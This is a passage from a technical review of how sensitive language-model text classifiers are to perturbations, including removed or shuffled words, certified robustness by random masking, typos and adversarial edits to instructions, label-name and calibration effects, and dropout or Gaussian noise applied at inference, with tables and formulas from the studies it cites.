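| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8% | 34.7% | 39.1% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 37.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 35.9% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 41.3% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.0% | 36.5% | 41.9% | 35.1% | 41.5% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2% | 33.2% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 34.6% |

Removing both stopwords and punctuation lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Guessing gives 25%, so the models lost 36% to 44% of their advantage over chance. Removing only punctuation changed accuracy by about one point, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on BABILong, a test that scatters relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of other text.

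Razzhigaev and colleagues think that models use such tokens to store information about the preceding text. To test this, they trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the beginning of a passage from the vectors of a single later token. The reconstruction worked best with determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks, and worst with nouns and adjectives. Their hypothesis also fits the finding of Tigges and colleagues that commas carry the sentiment of a review.

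The MMLU scores are weaker evidence for this explanation. Stopwords make up a large share of English text, and none of the conditions removed an equal number of other words for comparison. Standard stopword lists also tend to include "not", and removing it can reverse a question. GPT-4o's more careful selection should avoid most such changes of meaning. Scores still fell by 2 to 3 points with it, but it also produces choppy text unlike most of the models' training data.

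### Shuffled and reduced inputs

Earlier models often kept their answers when the input no longer made sense to people. Feng and colleagues showed this in 2018 by repeatedly removing the least important word as long as a model's answer stayed the same, which often left only one or two words.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, describe similar findings about word order. Sinha and colleagues found in 2021 that models gave the same label to many permutations of a sentence pair, and Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, reported comparable results for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Another 2021 study by Sinha and colleagues found that pre-training a model on shuffled text did little to harm its later performance. Nearly all of this work, however, used models fine-tuned for the task.

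To see whether the pattern holds for current models, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models, mostly without examples in the prompt. The main task was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The two datasets were MNLI, for which crowdworkers wrote hypotheses from simple instructions, and ANLI, for which people wrote hypotheses intended to fool strong models.

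Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that survives:

```
R = 100 · (perturbed accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)
```

For example, a fine-tuned RoBERTa got 87.8% on intact MNLI, where chance is 33.3%. With every noun missing, it had an *R* of 72, which means it labelled about 73% of the pairs correctly. The table gives *R* for all the systems.

| System | MNLI, no nouns | MNLI, no verbs | ANLI, no nouns | ANLI, no verbs |
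|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 81 | 24 | 66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 74 | 29 | 60 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 79 | 19 | 49 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 76 | 14 | 50 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 66 | 25 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 71 | 26 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 64 | 25 | 58 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 50 | 23 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 60 | 38 | 68 |

Current models also keep much of their accuracy on heavily reduced MNLI texts, though none keeps more than the fine-tuned RoBERTa. On ANLI, most score not far above chance once the nouns are removed. Grok 4.7 is the exception and scores similarly on both datasets. It was the only model that reasoned before answering, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task.

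Shuffling all the words had a larger effect. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran four models themselves instead of through a hosted service (Qwen, Muse Glimmer and the two OLMo models). With the words shuffled, these four kept 32% to 52% of their above-chance performance on MNLI and at most 27% on ANLI. Among the GLUE tasks, removing or shuffling words reduced performance most on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. Models kept most of their performance on SST-2, as one would expect if a few words determine the sentiment.

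Part of the loss in raw accuracy came from a shift towards one label. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items, up from 52% on intact text, and kept only 22% of its above-chance raw accuracy (*R* = 22). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then removed any constant preference for one label by subtracting each label's average score over all items before picking the highest, and *R* rose to 49. Deleting the nouns had shifted the margins of many texts in the same direction, and the correction shifted them back. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 do not return label scores, so their figures are uncorrected and may be too low.

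The models do much better on MNLI, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's preferred explanation is that small words in the hypothesis often indicate the label. Crowdworkers who needed a contradiction often wrote one with "not", "no" or "never", and these words remain when the nouns are removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also checked whether the models might remember the items from training. They searched OLMo's public training data and found that items whose premises appeared there were no more robust than the rest.

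They tested this on new items, based on text from after 1 September 2026. Some items imitated the style of MNLI, while others avoided the best-known cues. When nouns were removed, the eight models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words like "not", the models instead kept more on the other items (62% to 74%) than on the MNLI-style ones (42% to 59%), though Grok was not tested this way. The sets had only 168 and 148 items, but every model tested showed the same pattern. High accuracy on reduced text can come from a quirk of the dataset.

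Models can also answer correctly from what they learned in training. On BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions about biomedicine, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passage.

Word order seems to matter even less when a text states its conclusion outright. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to extract the answer to a competition maths problem from a scrambled written solution. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% when the words were shuffled, but only 1% for OLMo 3.1 32B and 3% for GPT-OSS-120B when the tokens were shuffled, which broke the words apart. Replacing the words with random ones was just as damaging. Although this task is not classification, the results again suggest that models depend more on intact words than on their order.

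### Guarantees from voting

Random masking can also protect a classifier. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues first described in a 2021 preprint, hides most of the words in a text at random, classifies what is left, repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common label.

If each copy of a 50-word text keeps 5 of the words, any given word is visible in 10% of the copies. When an attacker changes one word, the other 90% of the copies and their votes do not change. In the worst case, all the affected copies switch to the other label. With two labels, a vote share above 60% therefore stays above 50%, so changing a single word cannot overturn the result.

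For a text of *h* words with *k* kept, changing *d* words affects this share of the copies:

```
Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)
```

C(*h*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words out of *h*. The fraction is the chance that none of the changed words is visible. The vote share has to exceed 50% plus Δ:

| Words changed (of 50) | Copies affected | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
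| 2 | 19% | 69% |
| 3 | 28% | 78% |
| 4 | 35% | 85% |
| 5 | 42% | 92% |
| 6 | 49% | 99% |

Seven changed words affect more than half of the copies, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

These are shares of all possible copies, and this example has over two million. In practice, one classifies a sample of them and calculates a lower confidence limit for the share. If 62% of 5,000 sampled copies are classified as positive, the true share is above 60.9% with 95% confidence, which is enough to rule out a successful one-word attack. With only 100 sampled copies, the same 62% gives a limit of about 53%, which is too low to rule one out.

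The guarantee requires heavy masking. If each copy shows half of the words or more, changing one word affects at least half of the votes. But a classifier that sees so little of the text makes more mistakes. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on masked texts and reported these results, where "words guaranteed" is the number of changed words that at least half of the texts can withstand:

| Words hidden | AG News accuracy | Words guaranteed | SST-2 accuracy | Words guaranteed |
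|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

Raising the share of hidden words from 40% to 90% lowered clean accuracy on AG News by 5 points. On SST-2, raising it from 40% to 80% lowered clean accuracy by 10 points, and at 90% the classifier was no better than chance. The redundancy calculation explains the difference. If "love" is the only positive word in a review, it is missing from most copies once the masking rate exceeds 50%.

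The reported guarantees are probably too generous. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by β, the share of affected copies that voted for the winning label before the attack, rather than assuming that all of them did. They estimate β from the overall vote share, which is reasonable for a randomly chosen word. But an attacker would choose a word like "incredible", and nearly all copies that show it vote "positive", so the true β is close to 1.

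There also seems to be a counting error. With 40% of the words hidden, each word is visible in 60% of the copies, and even the more generous formula cannot guarantee anything against a one-word change. Yet the table lists a guarantee against one changed word. The loop in the published pseudocode returns the first number of changes that fails the test instead of the last that passes, which would make every figure one too high.

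Later work applied the method to prompted language models, where the choice of placeholder matters again. At high masking rates, Ji and colleagues deleted the placeholders instead of asking Alpaca to fill them in, because too little context was left for a sensible guess. To guarantee robustness to changes in 5% of the words on AG News, both their method and RanMASK hid 80% of the words, so they differed mainly in whether the placeholders stayed in. The share of texts with a guaranteed correct answer was 26% higher, in relative terms, without the placeholders. The comparison used only 100 texts, but it is more direct evidence that generative models handle missing words better than mask tokens.

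*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certified GPT-3.5 against an average of 1.58 changed words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK. All four figures apply to a shortened input. A language model selects the most important words, and the guarantee covers changes to those words. A change to the original text could alter which words are selected. CluCERT also replaces each hidden word with a synonym. This seems to undermine the proof, which requires that a hidden word has no influence on the masked copy of the text.

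Guarantees based on placeholders cover replaced words but not added or removed ones, because masked copies of a 50-word text and a 51-word text never have the same length. Deleting words instead of masking them avoids this problem. If an attacker inserts a word and the method deletes each word with probability 0.9, the inserted word is missing from 90% of the copies, and those copies match the ones the original text would have produced.

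*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. Above a minimum rate, it keeps about the same number of words on average from every text. If it keeps 10 words, it deletes 80% of a 50-word text and 95% of a 200-word text, so each word of the longer text appears in fewer copies and the guarantee covers more changes. On four datasets, including Yelp and IMDB reviews, this raised the average number of guaranteed edits by more than 50% compared with earlier methods, while clean accuracy fell by at most 2%. The classifier was again a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and certifying a single text took 4,000 classifications, which would require a lot of computation with a large language model.

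## Changes to the instruction and the label names

A typo in the instruction can change the labels of all the reviews, because the model reads the same instruction before each one, whereas a typo in a review can change only that review's label. If a typo in the instruction lowers every margin a little, the labels of all the reviews with narrow margins change together.

### One instruction, many answers

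Suppose a researcher tests 500 texts under each of five altered instructions. This gives 2,500 answers but a sample of only five instruction changes. If one change happens to severely lower accuracy, it affects a fifth of the answers, and adding more texts doesn't reduce that share because they are tested with the same five instructions.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the error of an average score into its sources. Leaving out the choice of model, repeated runs and interactions, the formula for *N* texts and *V* instructions is:

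```
variance of the average = (variance between texts) / N + (variance between instructions) / V
```

Suppose accuracy is about 80% and changing the instruction shifts it with a standard deviation of 4 points. Sampling 500 texts contributes a standard error (the typical error of an estimate) of 1.8 points. Sampling five instructions also contributes 1.8, and the two combine to 2.5 points. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent would give only 0.8. With 50,000 texts, the error from sampling texts falls to 0.2 points, but the error from sampling instructions stays at 1.8.

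More data can make a misleading result look more certain. Messing simulated this with comparisons of chatbot responses, scored by one language model with one prompt. At 2,000 comparisons, confidence intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time. Both the choice of scoring model and the prompt contributed to this error.

The measured effect of prompt wording depends on which prompts a study includes. On MMLU exam questions, four well-formed prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the error variance. A fifth prompt did not ask for a letter as the answer, and many responses hit the length limit. Messing excluded this prompt, but counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%.

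### Searching for the most harmful edit

In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) edited only the instruction. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large on grammatical acceptability (CoLA), sentiment (SST-2) and whether a passage contains the answer to a question (QNLI). Each task has two labels, and they used six zero-shot instructions per task.

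One tool, DeepWordBug, changed characters, turning "Evaluate" into "Evaluane" and "classify" into "clahsify". The other, TextFooler, replaced words with ones that have similar embeddings, turning "Evaluate the sentiment" into "Estimating the emotion". A greedy search tried many edits and kept those that lowered accuracy most, so the results are close to a worst case. The search did not change label names or stopwords.

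Word edits to the instruction reduced accuracy by an average of 17.4% in relative terms, and character edits reduced it by 7.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 80%, so these are drops of roughly 14 and 6 percentage points. Llama 3 lost 19.2% of its accuracy and Flan-T5 only 5.9%. Flan-T5's instruction training included these benchmark tasks, which probably helps it recognise a task even when the instruction has been altered.

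Agrawal and colleagues then compared several remedies:

| Remedy | Relative drop, word edits | Relative drop, character edits | Change in average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% | |
| Perplexity smoothing | 18.2% | 11.0% | 16% larger |
| Instruction ensembling | 13.0% | 3.7% | 33% smaller |
| Representation alignment | 11.3% | 5.3% | 34% smaller |
| Self-denoising | 13.0% | 1.6% | 42% smaller |
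| Repeated self-denoising | 12.5% | 1.5% | 44% smaller |
| Repeated self-denoising, fine-tuned | 7.2% | 3.0% | 59% smaller |

In self-denoising, the model first rewrites the damaged instruction, guided by a few examples of repairs. The repeated version does this up to five times. Ensembling generates five repaired versions and takes a majority vote over their labels. Representation alignment trains a small set of added parameters so that the damaged instruction produces nearly the same activations as the clean one. Perplexity smoothing swaps important words for ones that make the instruction more predictable to GPT-2. This made the results worse, presumably because a fluent instruction can still describe the wrong task.

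All the texts in a dataset share one instruction, so noise in it can affect every classification, but it also needs only one repair. Self-denoising therefore takes less compute than ensembling, which classifies every text five times. The fine-tuned version of self-denoising cut the average drop in accuracy from about 10 points to 4, but lowered clean accuracy by one point. Its training data included edits made by both tools on other datasets, so it may do less well against unfamiliar kinds of edits.

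Misspelled instructions also lower the scores of newer models. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) used IFEval, which tests how precisely models follow instructions and does not involve classification. At a typo rate of 0.7, far higher than ordinary careless typing would produce, GPT-5.2's score fell from 78% to 53% and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 57% to 43%.

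### Which words matter

A search for harmful edits finds weak points but does not rank the words of an instruction. Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, designed the ZIP score (Zero-shot Importance of Perturbation) for this purpose. For each word in a prompt, GPT-4 proposes synonyms and related words, and one version simply omits the word. Two filters remove versions that are ungrammatical or too far from the original, which leaves about nine per word. The model then answers the same questions with the original prompt and with each altered version:

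```
ZIP score of a word = 100 × (answers that changed) / (answers compared)
```

With 150 questions and nine versions, a word has 1,350 comparisons, so if 54 answers change, its score is 4. Answers can also change without any edit, because Gohari Sadr and colleagues sampled the model's output with some randomness. They therefore reran the original prompt equally often and called a word significant only if its edits changed clearly more answers than the reruns did.

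The first test of the method used 20 prompts with an obvious key word, such as "Say the word green". With GPT-4o mini, the method gave the key word the highest score in 90% of the prompts. LIME, an older method that deletes random words and fits a linear model to the effects, did so in 60%.

The main experiments used general reasoning prompts. For "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4o mini gave these results:

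| Task | Accuracy | Highest-scoring word | ZIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 68.3% | step-by-step | 28.4 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 91.6% | step-by-step | 5.8 |
| BIG-bench (common-sense reasoning) | 96.9% | think | 3.8 |

None of the tasks that Gohari Sadr and colleagues call classification involves sorting texts into named categories. The method would work for that too, and could be used to test whether "sentiment" or "exactly one" matters more in a classifier's prompt.

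They conclude that prompts matter more on harder tasks. This fits the idea that hard questions have narrow margins, but much of the high AQUA-RAT score may not depend on any particular word. In another prompt, "description", "ignore" and "irrelevant" scored 30.7, 30.4 and 30.3, which suggests that many answers on this task change whichever word one edits.

A high ZIP score also does not mean that accuracy fell, because changing an answer can correct it. Deleting "step-by-step" from "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" improved GPT-4o mini's accuracy.

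### Label names and label priors

Some instructions favour one label before the model has seen any text. Qian and colleagues gave Llama 2 a text unrelated to either label, "tree" or "insect". The model strongly preferred "tree" when the prompt ended "It is a" and "insect" when it ended "It is an". The extra letter shifts the scores towards "insect" for every text in the dataset.

With two labels, we can treat the difference between their scores as a sum:

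```
score("positive") − score("negative") = evidence in the text + prior preference for "positive"
```

The model answers "positive" when the sum of its prior preference and the evidence from the text is above zero. Suppose it gives an empty text "positive" with a probability of 80% and "negative" with 20%. The prior preference is then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A mildly negative review with evidence of −1 has a sum of +0.39, so the model labels it "positive". The decision boundary for the evidence has moved from 0 to −1.39, and every review with evidence between these values gets the wrong label.

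Contextual calibration tries to undo this shift by measuring the model's label preference on inputs without content and subtracting it. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies the method to prompts with worked examples, averages the preference over "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. In the zero-shot tests by Qian and colleagues, calibration raised Llama 2 13B's mean accuracy from 56.5% to between 58.5% and 62.2%, depending on the content-free input. Accuracy still varied with the prompt's wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 10 points without calibration, 9 to 10 with two of the inputs and 15 with "N/A".

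Calibration can also fail completely when labels have several tokens. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, calibration lowered the average macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on eight zero-shot datasets from 30.6 to 5.7. On AG News, which has four equally frequent labels, the score was 10.0, the same as a classifier would get by giving every text the same label. A likely cause is that a long label has a tiny probability on an empty input, so correcting for it boosts that label far too much. A version of calibration that also adjusts for label length averaged 46.7.

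The choice between synonyms for the labels can also change the prediction. Suppose the model's next-token probabilities are 0.10 for "positive", 0.20 for "good", 0.12 for "negative" and 0.03 for "bad". The two favourable words have twice the total probability of the two unfavourable ones, but the prediction is "good" only if the labels are "good" and "bad". If they are "positive" and "negative", the prediction is "negative".

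In *The Silent Vote*, Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) recover some of this lost probability by counting each of the 50 most likely next tokens towards a label if the token's embedding is similar enough to the label's. This raised macro-F1 by 2 to 4 points for two small models on emotion and toxicity datasets. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), which classified Reddit responses to misinformation, found that more detailed labels helped only when they matched how people discussed the topic.

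### Prompts that leave the labels out

Many experiments on prompt sensitivity use prompts like "In summary, the film was", with no task description or list of labels. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that these minimal prompts account for much of the sensitivity. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten full instructions. With label scoring, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a mean accuracy on SST-2 of 69% for minimal prompts and 85% for full instructions, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 7 to 4 points. On AG News, however, full instructions lowered the accuracy of all three base models.

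With minimal prompts, the label words often had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, so the experimenter was comparing words that the model was very unlikely to write next. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found a related problem in multiple-choice science questions. Across 12 prompt templates, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points when they compared the scores of the answer options, and 0.5 points when another language model judged Gemma's written answers.

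### Placeholding Parallel Prediction

Qian and colleagues kept the minimal prompts but looked for the label beyond the first predicted word. For example, Llama 2 13B continues "My ACL paper is accepted. It is" with "a very good paper", where the third word reveals the sentiment. Their method, Placeholding Parallel Prediction, estimates how likely each label word is at many later positions without generating any text.

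To calculate exactly how likely "good" is as the third word, one would have to consider every possible pair of tokens before it. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion pairs. The method approximates this sum as follows:

1. Insert the text into the prompt and append a row of placeholders. Qian and colleagues used Llama 2's token for unknown characters, 512 times.
2. Run the model once. It produces next-token probabilities at every position, including after each placeholder.
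3. Treat the probabilities after two placeholders as an estimate for the third word, those after three as an estimate for the fourth, and so on.
4. Compare the label words at these positions. For the 13B model, Qian and colleagues used one position, which lay further along for longer inputs. For the 70B model, they calibrated the scores over a range of positions and let the positions vote.

The standard deviations below are across the 30 or more prompts for each dataset, in percentage points:

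| Model and dataset | Next token: accuracy | SD | With placeholders: accuracy | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, IMDB | 68.1% | 10.0 | 82.4% | 0.2 |
| 13B, average of seven | 56.5% | 10.2 | 68.7% | 0.9 |
| 70B, SST-2 | 57.3% | 6.1 | 71.1% | 8.4 |
| 70B, average of seven | 53.3% | 9.0 | 67.5% | 6.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 98% in standard deviation, comes from the first row. The average reduction was 91% for the 13B model and 33% for the 70B model, whose standard deviation rose on two datasets. Qian and colleagues chose the position or range separately for each dataset, which a user without labelled data could not do reliably. Using a single setting for all datasets still improved both measures on average.

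The method seems to work partly by weakening the prompt's influence. On IMDB, the 13B model was as accurate with no prompt (82.5%) as with the written prompts. Weaker influence is convenient when the prompt is a vague fragment, but it could be a disadvantage when an instruction defines the categories in detail.

None of these figures measures robustness to corrupted texts, because the reviews and news items were intact and the alternative prompts were well formed, with no typos. If a misspelling made the word "incredible" unrecognizable in a review, the model would receive the same damaged review with every prompt. It could then give the same wrong label each time, and the standard deviation across prompts would be zero.

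Pecher and colleagues saw this kind of consistent but poor performance when they tried placeholders on other Llama models. On SST-2, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 83% to 51%, about chance level, and its score was the same for all ten minimal prompts. Their results may differ from those of Qian and colleagues partly because they combined the scores across the placeholders, while Qian and colleagues had picked a position for each dataset with the 13B model.

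Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li (2023), in *Zero-shot Approach to Overcome Perturbation Sensitivity of Prompts*, ranked prompts for BERT-type models without labelled data by editing the input text and checking whether the predicted label changed as it should. If "battery life was great" becomes "battery life was terrible", the label should flip, and if "great" becomes "excellent", it should stay the same. A classifier that always gives the same label passes the second check but fails the first.

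## Dropout and Gaussian noise inside the model

Dropout and Gaussian noise randomly alter a model's internal activations, without targeting any particular word or idea. This can make the model misclassify a review even though the input text is unchanged. Both methods therefore test the model's computation separately from its tokenizer and the wording of the prompt.

### The dropout formula

Let *h* be one entry of an activation vector and *p* the dropout rate. Dropout replaces *h* with

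```
h' = m · h / (1 − p),   where m = 1 with probability 1 − p, and m = 0 otherwise
```

With *p* = 0.25, an entry of 3 becomes 4 three times out of four and 0 the rest of the time. The average is still 3, which is the purpose of dividing by 1 − *p*:

```
mean of h'     = (1 − p) · h/(1 − p) + p · 0    = h
variance of h' = (1 − p) · h²/(1 − p)² − h²     = h² · p/(1 − p)
```

The standard deviation is the size of *h* times √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This factor is the same for every entry, so the typical disturbance to the whole vector is √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) times as long as the original vector.

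| Dropout rate | Disturbance relative to the signal | Cosine similarity to the original vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 1.22 | 0.63 |

Even low dropout rates disturb the vector considerably. Dropping 1% of the entries disturbs it by a tenth of its length, and dropping 10% disturbs it by a third. At a rate of 0.5, the disturbance is as large as the vector itself.

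The cosine similarity is about √(1 − *p*) if the vector has many entries and no small group of them dominates. It is a useful second measure because most language models rescale the running vector before each block, so its direction matters more than its length. Applying dropout only to one block's output changes the running vector less than the table suggests, because the earlier blocks' contributions stay intact.

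### Gaussian noise on the same scale

Gaussian noise adds a random number to each entry:

```
h' = h + ε,   where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ
```

The mean is again unchanged, but the size of the disturbance no longer depends on *h*. Noise with σ = 0.1 disturbs a vector whose entries are around 1 by a tenth of its length. If the entries are around 0.1, the same noise is as large as the signal. A value of σ therefore says little until one divides it by the typical (root-mean-square) size of the entries. Calling this ratio *r*, we can convert between the two perturbations:

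```
r = σ / typical entry size
r = √(p/(1 − p)),   or equivalently   p = r²/(1 + r²)
```

Noise a fifth as long as the vector, for example, corresponds to a dropout rate of about 4%.

Even at the same overall size, dropout perturbs each entry in proportion to its magnitude, while Gaussian noise perturbs all entries equally. For a vector with entries 10 and 0.1, dropout at a rate of 0.1 gives standard deviations of 3.3 and 0.033. Gaussian noise of the same total size gives both entries a standard deviation of 2.4, which is much larger than the small entry itself. Gaussian noise is therefore more harmful when important information is in small entries, and dropout is more harmful when it is in a few large ones.

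An intermediate version multiplies each entry by a normally distributed number with mean 1 and variance *p*/(1 − *p*). It has the same mean and variance as dropout but does not set entries to zero. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) cites earlier work in which this version worked as well as or better than ordinary dropout for training neural networks.

### Why a large disturbance can leave the label unchanged

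A disturbance as long as the vector itself sounds fatal, but the label depends only on the margin. Each entry of the final vector contributes some amount *c* to the margin, and dropout applied to that vector gives the margin this spread:

```
standard deviation of the margin = √(p/(1 − p)) · √(c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …)
```

Suppose the margin is 3 and 4,096 entries contribute equally to it. At a dropout rate of 0.5, each contribution either doubles or disappears. These changes nearly cancel out, so the margin's standard deviation is only 3/√4,096, or about 0.05, and the label almost never changes. If only four entries contribute equally, the standard deviation is 1.5, and one time in sixteen all four disappear and leave a tie. Redundancy protects against dropped entries for the same reason that it protects against deleted words.

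In a real model, some contributions to the margin are positive and others are negative. A margin of 3 can come from positive contributions totaling 100 and negative ones totaling −97. Dropout disturbs all of them, so the margin varies more than in the example with equal contributions. The formula also covers only noise in the final vector, not in earlier layers.

### Dropout in training

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, where a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Because any entry can be set to zero at any training step, the network cannot rely on a single one and has to learn several ways to produce the same output. After training, engineers switch dropout off and use the whole network.

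Overfitting is mainly a problem when a network trains on the same examples many times. Developers usually train large language models on so much text that each passage appears about once, so there is little overfitting to prevent, and dropout rates have fallen accordingly. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) recounts that Hinton's team used a rate of 0.5, the developers of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1, and Meta's report on LLaMA mentions no dropout.

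One study tested whether to omit dropout by training BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at dropout rates between 0 and 0.3. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on grammar and question answering, and slightly higher on natural language inference. Models trained with dropout for only the first 35% of training also did worse than those trained without it.

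They also found that one of two editing methods changed facts more easily in the BERT models trained without dropout. They suspect that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, all of which an editor has to change. If so, a model trained without dropout may also lack the spare copies that would help it keep working when dropout is applied later.

Some developers still use dropout. Fornasiere and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2026 model MAI-Thinking-1 as an example of ordinary dropout at large scale. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that high dropout rates hurt performance when the training data contain little repetition, but greatly reduce the damage from extreme repetition. Dropout could therefore become more common again if developers run short of new text.

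Switching on dropout at inference disturbs a model trained without it in a way its parameters were never adjusted for. The rescaling preserves the average of each entry, but not the average of what later blocks compute from that entry. For example, a unit might output the amount by which its input exceeds 5, and 0 for smaller inputs. An input of 4 then gives 0. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the input becomes 8 or 0, so the output is 3 or 0, and its average is 1.5. Training with dropout can adjust the parameters to compensate for such shifts.

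### Dropping 1% of the entries

Research on hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers, provides a small test of this situation. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) add random numbers to a model's MLP activations, have it answer the same question ten times and measure how much the answers vary. More variation suggests that the answer is wrong. The noise reveals which answers led the alternatives by only a small margin.

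In an appendix, they replaced the added noise with dropout, setting 1% of the outputs of the higher MLP layers to zero. The task was CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

| Perturbation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.11% |
| Added noise | 70.83% |
| 1% dropout | 67.50% |

On the 1,221 validation questions, dropout reduces the number of correct answers by about 32, and added noise increases it by about 9. Each accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 points from the sampling of questions alone. The differences between conditions are more precise because every condition uses the same questions, but the 0.7-point gain under noise could still easily be chance.

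Liu, Pourreza and colleagues suggest that added noise leaves the original information in place, while dropout can delete a unit on which the answer depends. That is plausible, but their two perturbations also differ in other ways. The added noise was uniform, not Gaussian, and always positive. They drew one noise vector per answer and reused it for every token and every selected layer, whereas standard dropout makes a new random selection each time. They also did not match the two perturbations in size. A dropout rate of 1% disturbs the signal by a tenth of its size, and the added noise may have been weaker or stronger than that.

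Other tests in the same paper suggest that the exact distribution of the added noise matters little. With Llama 3.2 3B on the same questions, accuracy was 72.1% without noise, 72.5% with positive noise and 72.2% with noise centred on zero. Gaussian noise, cut off at the same limits and with the same mean and variance as the uniform noise, was almost equally good for detecting wrong answers.

The best noise limit depends on the layer. In a 32-layer model, the limit that worked best for detecting wrong answers was 0.05 in the upper layers and 0.01 in the middle or lower layers. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues chose 0.005 for perturbing all the layers at once. Noise that enters early passes through more blocks, and noise from several layers adds up. Independent noise of equal size added at 12 layers typically sums to √12, or about 3.5, times the size of the noise from one layer, because the draws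 partly cancel. Adding the same vector 12 times makes it 12 times as large. These figures exclude any changes that later blocks make to the noise.

A loss at 1% dropout seems to conflict with the finding of Fornasiere and colleagues that models still answered easy questions with almost half of the entries dropped, but they perturbed only one sentence of the prompt and read the answer from a single prediction. The CommonsenseQA prompts contained worked examples with reasoning, and the model wrote out its own reasoning before answering, where one wrong word can lead to others. The questions were also harder. The model got 30% wrong even without a perturbation, so many margins were probably narrow. A zero-shot classifier that returns its label from one prediction would avoid errors building up in written reasoning, but it could still have narrow margins on hard questions.

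### Dropout in 19 small fine-tuned models

Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, compared more models and higher dropout rates. They fine-tuned 19 models on 800 labelled examples of the task and tested them on 200 more, so the study is not zero-shot. The models include versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and the largest has only 355 million parameters.

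Half of the test items ask whether a given answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage is correct, which Caiado and Hahsler call a memory task. The other half, the reasoning task, asks whether a sentence is the right continuation of an everyday scene. Both have two labels, so guessing gives 50%. Each model classified every item 100 times under each of five settings. Averaged over the 19 models, the accuracies were:

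| Attention dropout | MLP dropout | Memory task | Reasoning task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 58.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 53.3% | 49.7% |

Attention dropout sets random attention weights to zero, so it works like a random version of blocked attention. At a rate of 0.6, it lowered the models' scores on the memory task by more than 20 points, even though the MLP dropout rate stayed at 0.1. A high MLP dropout rate lowered scores slightly more, to near chance.

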